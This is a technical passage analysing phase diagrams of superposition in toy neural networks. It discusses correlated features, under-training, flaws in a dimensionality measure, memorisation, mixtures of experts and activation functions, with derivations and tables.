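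The table also shows that the three outcomes in the original phase diagram are not enough to describe correlated data. "Shared" covers both an antipodal pair, which keeps two features distinguishable unless they occur together, and a merged pair, which keeps only their sum. Both have a capacity of 1/2. Their squared lengths differ for this pair of features, but in a larger network a length between 0 and 1 can have other causes. A better description would report the sign of each overlap and how well a linear and a nonlinear decoder recover the feature.

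When features are correlated, the label "ignored" also becomes ambiguous, because a feature without its own direction can still be partly recovered from a correlated feature that the network stores. A feature can also have a direction in a meaningful place and still be poorly recovered. Prieto and colleagues found that words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance still formed clusters by topic. The network had placed these words near related ones without storing enough to tell them apart.

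Whether a merged feature counts as a success depends on what the features are for. Shi and colleagues note that methods searching for a separate direction for each property may treat merging as a failure, even where merging gives the network the lowest loss.

### Why frequency and correlation are hard to separate in text

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so the most frequent words in the 800-dimensional network occur far more often than most of the others. High frequency alone may not explain linear superposition, because frequent words also have more variance, and so influence the leading principal components more, and they co-occur with many other words. A simple control would shuffle each word's occurrences among the passages, which keeps every frequency but removes the correlations. If the same 522 words still passed the linear test, frequency alone could explain the result.

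When Prieto and colleagues used longer passages, the data became both denser and more correlated. More words were active in each input, fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output. The sparsity axis of a phase diagram cannot represent this combination.

Different groups of words also change at different widths. In narrow networks, the months and the first ten Roman numerals were each arranged in an order that followed their co-occurrence. As the width increased, the months became nearly orthogonal while the Roman numerals kept their structure. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since the months are more common and receive more space. One network can therefore contain some correlated groups whose features have almost dedicated dimensions and others whose features still share dimensions.

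Clusters of related words also persisted over a wider range of widths when the network was trained with weight decay. The two-feature calculation may explain why. The squared lengths of a merged pair add up to 1, compared with 2 for an antipodal pair, so a penalty on large weights favours merging (derived here).

Even the usual measure of correlation depends on frequency. Suppose a word that appears in 0.1% of passages always appears with another word that is in 10% of them. The correlation coefficient between the two is only 0.095 (calculated here). The relevant number for the antipodal boundary is the conditional frequency of the common word given the rare one, which is 1.

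Synthetic data allows feature frequency and correlation to be set separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw correlated Gaussian variables, one per feature, and activate each feature when its variable exceeds a threshold. The threshold sets the feature's frequency, and the correlations between the Gaussians control which features occur together. But even with a fixed Gaussian correlation, the conditional frequency, which is how often one feature is active when another is, changes with sparsity. With a Gaussian correlation of 0.5, if two features are each active on 10% of inputs, one is active on about 32% of the inputs where the other is. If each is active on only 0.1% of inputs, this falls to about 5% (calculated here). Reports of experiments that vary the sparsity of correlated features should therefore specify whether the Gaussian correlation or the conditional frequency is held constant.

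### Which conclusions survive correlation

The geometric limits still hold when features are not independent, because they depend only on the directions, not the data. Capacities add up to at most the width m, and at most 2m non-zero directions can avoid positive overlaps. But a positive overlap, which only causes false outputs when features are independent, can also help the network when they are not.

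Comparing the losses of candidate arrangements still works if the candidates include merged solutions and the calculation uses joint frequencies instead of products of individual frequencies. The boundary p = 4r/(2 + 5r) and the rule that sufficiently sparse features always share a dimension hold only if features become less likely to accompany each other as they become rarer.

The approximation based on inputs with one active feature can fail no matter how sparse the data are. If ten features always occur together, no input contains exactly one of them, so the losses on inputs with many active features determine the best arrangement.

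When features are correlated, a network short of space also may not keep the most frequent ones. A linear network with equal importances keeps the m leading principal components, which need not correspond to single features. Suppose ten on/off features are each active on 1% of inputs and always occur together. Their common component has a variance of 0.099, compared with 0.09 for an independent feature active on 10% of inputs (calculated here). A linear network with room for only one component should therefore keep the ten rare features and drop the frequent one. In weak superposition under a power law, the ReLU network behaves much like a linear one, so the cut-off may fall between groups of features that occur together rather than at a particular frequency rank.

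## How much of a phase diagram comes from training, measurement and architecture?

The boundaries derived so far come from comparing losses, so they describe the solution with the lowest loss. A diagram made from trained networks shows the solution that training reached in one architecture, classified by the experimenter's chosen measure. The two can differ, especially when some features are rare, because training then provides little information about them.

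### Under-training that looks like superposition

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026), the independent researcher Mohamed Bal repeated the equal-importance experiments with 20 hidden dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 features. He tested seven sparsity levels from 0 to 0.99 and trained three networks with different random seeds for each combination.

With 20 features, the network has enough dimensions for all of them, so the best solution gives each feature its own dimension at every sparsity. But after 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared to share dimensions at S = 0.95, and about 82% at S = 0.99. When Bal trained these networks for 8,000 steps instead, every feature got its own dimension and the loss fell to about zero.

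He could recognise the error because he knew the correct answer for 20 features. With 40 or more, we expect some sharing, so an under-trained network would look like an ordinary part of the phase diagram. Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out under-training, because all the seeds train for the same number of steps. Training for longer and checking whether the classification changes is a better test.

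When frequencies follow a power law, under-training can make features look ignored instead of shared. In the network Chen and colleagues trained without superposition, the student's coefficient for feature i reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−c p_i t) of its target by time t, where p_i is the feature's frequency and c depends on the learning rate. When a feature with p = 0.01 has reached 99% of its target, one with p = 0.00001 has reached about 0.5% (calculated here). The network has a dimension for every feature, so its best solution represents both, but partway through training it would appear to keep the frequent features and ignore the tail, much like a network in weak superposition.

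The cut-off keeps moving with further training if training is incomplete, but stays where it is once the network has converged. In the incomplete case, at a frequency exponent of 1.1, training ten times as long multiplies the rank of the last learned feature by about 8 (calculated here).

Guo and colleagues trained their networks for 30,000 steps and compared the number of represented features with the number that minimises their calculated loss. The two numbers agreed well across widths, so incomplete training is unlikely to explain why those networks ignored features. But each feature in that comparison was active on 0.5% of inputs, which is more often than features in the tail of a power law.

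### How many examples does a rare feature get?

Bal attributes the slow convergence to rare features appearing in few batches. The table shows how many examples of a feature a fixed training budget provides. The batch size of 1,024 inputs per step is this report's assumption, not Bal's.

| Training steps | Total inputs | Examples at p = 0.01 | Examples at p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1.5 million | 15,360 | 15 |
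| 8,000 | 8.2 million | 81,920 | 82 |

With this batch size, about 15,000 examples per feature were too few for the networks at S = 0.99. Whatever the batch size, a network would need 8 million steps to get as many examples of the rarer feature as it gets of the more common one in 8,000 steps.

The rarer feature would also be absent from about 99% of batches. On those steps its correct output is zero, so any error comes from other features. Training reduces this error by lowering the feature's bias, or by shortening or turning its direction, and until the feature next appears, nothing favours storing it (derived here). Weight decay, if used, shortens the direction further.

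An experimenter can avoid some of this by sampling inputs with rare features more often and weighting them correspondingly less in the loss. This leaves the expected loss, and therefore the best solution, unchanged.

### A measure that scores every feature as dedicated

Bal counted a feature as dedicated if its dimensionality was above 0.9. The table gives the average fraction of dedicated features in his networks. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.07.

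| Sparsity S | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The values of 1.00 cannot mean that every feature has its own dimension, since only 20 features can.

The formula explains the discrepancy. Bal defines dimensionality as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

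whereas Elhage and colleagues use the unit vector Ŵ_i in the denominator. Their measure, which is identical to capacity, equals Bal's multiplied by ‖W_i‖².

This factor matters most when features are dense. If equally important features are always active, a linear network does best when WᵀW is a projection onto any 20-dimensional subspace. Then Σ_j (W_i·W_j)² equals ‖W_i‖², so Bal's formula gives every feature a score of 1, however the features share the space (derived here). The original measure gives ‖W_i‖² instead, which averages 0.5 for 40 features, 0.25 for 80 and 0.125 for 160.

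The table is therefore better read as showing where the network stops behaving like a linear one. This has already begun at S = 0.3 with 40 features, but happens closer to S = 0.6 with 80 or 160. The paper's caption says that superposition dominates at lower sparsity when there are more features per dimension, but the change from 40 to 80 features shows the opposite. One possible reason is that 40 features fit exactly into 20 antipodal pairs, while a network with 80 features must still ignore some or accept positive overlaps.

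Bal warns that his measure does not account for a direction's length. In his example, two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third has the negligible direction (0.000001, 0.000001). The third scores 1, so a feature the model ignores is mistaken for one with a dedicated dimension. The original formula scores it at about 2 × 10^(−12), so in this example the error comes from the missing factor.

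The original measure has a narrower version of the same flaw (derived here). If a direction is orthogonal to all the others, its capacity is 1 however short it is. This can happen only if no other feature uses that dimension, for example because strong weight decay has left it empty or because the network is still learning a rare feature. The length is therefore worth checking whichever formula is used, as Bal did.

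Restoring the factor also explains why the capacities in the run with 160 features at S = 0.99 seemed to add up to much less than the network's width of 20. They were about 0.11 instead of 0.08, and added up to about 18. Bal describes this run as a third regime, "diffuse sharing", which his three categories did not cover. By the original measure, though, its features narrowly pass his threshold of 0.1 for shared features. That threshold is too high for such a crowded network in any case, since 160 features in 20 dimensions can have an average capacity of at most 0.125.

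### Small datasets and memorised examples

Most toy-model experiments generate new inputs at every step, but *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) trained the network repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. The experiments used 10,000 equally important features, each active on 0.1% of inputs, and most used only two hidden dimensions. Each input was also rescaled to length 1, which makes examples easier to memorise.

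With few training examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the examples' hidden vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had stored examples, rather than features, in superposition. With many examples, five features formed a pentagon and the network barely represented the other 9,995. Between these regimes, the loss on new inputs rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent.

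The small-data network could reproduce its training inputs, but someone who looked only at its feature directions might conclude that it had learned almost nothing. Comparing its loss on training inputs with its loss on new ones would distinguish memorization from a failure to learn.

The network switched to storing features when the dataset reached about 5,000 examples. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the experiment in a comment published with the paper, found the switch at 20,000, and neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference. Each feature appears about 5 times in the smaller dataset and 20 times in the larger one (calculated here). Jermyn then varied the sparsity and found that networks learned features once the dataset contained each one roughly ten times. Changing the weight decay did not change this threshold. The relationship was less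 exact in networks with more hidden dimensions.

If the same rule holds when frequencies differ, which these experiments did not test, a feature with p = 0.01 would need a dataset of about 1,000 examples and one with p = 0.00001 would need about a million. A network trained on a dataset that is large enough for common features but too small for rare ones might learn the common features and memorise particular examples that contain the rare ones. A phase diagram based on feature directions would then show the rare features as ignored.

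Ten occurrences are enough only if training repeats them many times. Henighan and colleagues used the whole dataset in each of 50,000 updates, so a feature with ten occurrences appeared 500,000 times during training. In the earlier example with fresh inputs, the rarest feature appeared only 82 times in 8,000 steps.

Rare features may also compete with duplicated examples. When Jermyn included one input five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network stored that input in place of one of the five features it would otherwise have learned. With more than five such inputs, it stored five of them and none of those features.

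Training for longer does not always help when the dataset is fixed. With 10,000 examples, some networks briefly learned features but lost them by the end of training. Henighan and colleagues also note that very sparse features make gradients noisier. Like Elhage and colleagues, they had difficulty training two-dimensional networks, which are the easiest to draw. Their results were much more consistent with more than three hidden dimensions.

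### Phase diagrams for mixtures of experts

In a mixture of experts, a router sends each input to one or more of several smaller networks, called experts. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) gave each expert its own weight matrix and bias, and drew a separate phase diagram for each. The router sent each input to one expert, and an extra loss term encouraged it to use all of them.

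The experiments covered two features with one dimension per expert, three features with one, and three features with two. The number of experts ranged from one to the number of features, sparsity from 0.1 to 1, and the relative importance of the last feature from 0.1 to 3. Ten models were trained for each combination, and the one with the lowest loss was kept.

These ranges emphasise a different part of the diagram from the original experiment, in which importance went up to 10. If the steps in sparsity are equal, frequencies below 0.1 occupy only a ninth of the axis, compared with half of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 0.01.

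The boundaries were sharp with a single expert, which makes the network an ordinary dense one. With two or more, they mostly became gradual, and one expert tended to specialise in the most important feature. Model selection does not explain the gradual boundaries, because Chaudhari and colleagues kept only the best model, which should make a boundary sharper. Averaging several models, as Elhage and colleagues did, can blur a sharp boundary if the models settle in different solutions.

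In some two-expert diagrams, dedicated, shared and ignored features were heavily mixed at sparsities between about 0.48 and 0.7. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the competing solutions have similar losses there, so training does not consistently reach the same one. They also found that the loss varied more between neighbouring points as they added experts, and attribute this to less stable training. Neighbouring points may also differ because experts are interchangeable, so "expert 1" can have different roles in separately trained models unless the experimenter matches the experts.

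A small example (derived here) shows how routing can remove a phase change altogether. Take two equally important features and two experts with one dimension each. The router sends each input to expert 1 if feature 1 is larger and to expert 2 if feature 2 is larger. Each expert stores only its own feature and predicts a constant for the other. If an input has only one active feature, the right expert receives it, so the main error is in the smaller of two active features. With the best constant, the loss is

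L_routed = p²/6 − p⁴/9

This loss is lower at every frequency than that of a dense network that ignores one feature or stores an antipodal pair. At p = 0.5, for example, it is 0.035, compared with 0.104 for ignoring a feature and 0.083 for the pair. Each expert therefore has one dedicated feature at every sparsity.

Routing also changes the data that each expert receives. In this example with p = 0.1, feature 1 is active on every non-empty input sent to expert 1, while feature 2 is active on only about 5% of them. The phase diagram's sparsity axis therefore describes the whole dataset but no longer the inputs an expert learns from.

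Part of the difference comes from extra dimensions. Chaudhari and colleagues fixed the number of dimensions active on each input, so adding experts increased the total. Two experts with one dimension each have two dimensions for two features, and a dense network with two dimensions would reconstruct every input perfectly. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture preserves the extra feature in this case because it has the capacity.

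A separate experiment kept the total size equal, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The dense network represented more features per dimension than the mixtures, and this number fell as the experts became more numerous and smaller. Less superposition made the individual experts easier to interpret, but the mixtures had a higher reconstruction loss than the dense network at every sparsity, usually by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap narrowed with more experts.

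### Other activation functions

The activation function determines whether negative interference causes an error. Lad and Kostolansky compared ReLU with five alternatives in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* (2023). They used ten features in five dimensions, with geometric importance, and drew phase diagrams for two features in one dimension:

| Activation function | Main result |
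|---|---|
| ReLU | Sharing at every tested importance once p was below about 0.1 |
| GeLU and SiLU (smooth versions of ReLU) | Substantial regions with dedicated features even at high sparsity |
| Sigmoid | A phase diagram similar to ReLU's, but sharing in all neurons of the larger network at any non-zero sparsity |
| Tanh | Almost no superposition, much like a linear network |
| SoLU (each value multiplied by its softmax) | Some sharing of every feature at every sparsity in the larger network |

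Tanh behaves almost like a linear function here because it turns negative interference into negative outputs where the correct output is zero. Lad and Kostolansky also interpret the shared region for ReLU and sigmoid as an inability to encode sparse features. For ReLU, the earlier loss calculation contradicts this, because an antipodal pair reconstructs its features more accurately as they become rarer.

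The large dedicated regions with GeLU are harder to explain. When one feature of an antipodal pair is active, GeLU leaves a small negative output for the other, with an average squared error of about 0.02. Ignoring a rare feature causes an average squared error of about 0.33 when that feature is active. With directions of length 1 and no bias, GeLU's error should therefore rule out sharing only if one feature is more than about 15 times as important as the other (derived here). This effect seems too weak to produce such large regions, so part of the difference may come from training. Scherlis and colleagues had found the same general shape with ReLU and GeLU in their own model.

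Changing the activation function can also invalidate the use of length to classify features. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so it needs a strongly negative bias to output nearly zero. To output 0.01 for an inactive feature and 0.9 for an active value of 0.9, the feature's direction would need a squared length of about 7.5 (calculated here). A length near 1, which indicates a represented feature in the ReLU model, would mean something quite different in a sigmoid model.

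*Controlling Superposition* changes the activation function gradually by using a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope *a* instead of setting them to zero. A slope of 0 gives the ordinary ReLU and a slope of 1 gives a linear network.

We can calculate the effect on two very rare features that share one dimension, with importances 1 and r, where r is at most 1. If the lengths of their directions can adjust, the less important feature keeps some length only when

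a² < 2r/(1 + r)

At r = 0.1, this requires a slope below 0.43, while at equal importance any slope below 1 is enough (derived here). As the slope approaches the limit, the feature's length falls smoothly to zero. A network can therefore stop representing a feature gradually, as well as through the abrupt change from sharing to ignoring in the original diagram.

The need for a nonlinearity also depends on the loss function. If the loss counts only the active feature's output, false outputs for other features do not add to it. A linear network can then represent any number of features as unit vectors in two dimensions and still have zero loss when one feature is active at a time (derived here).
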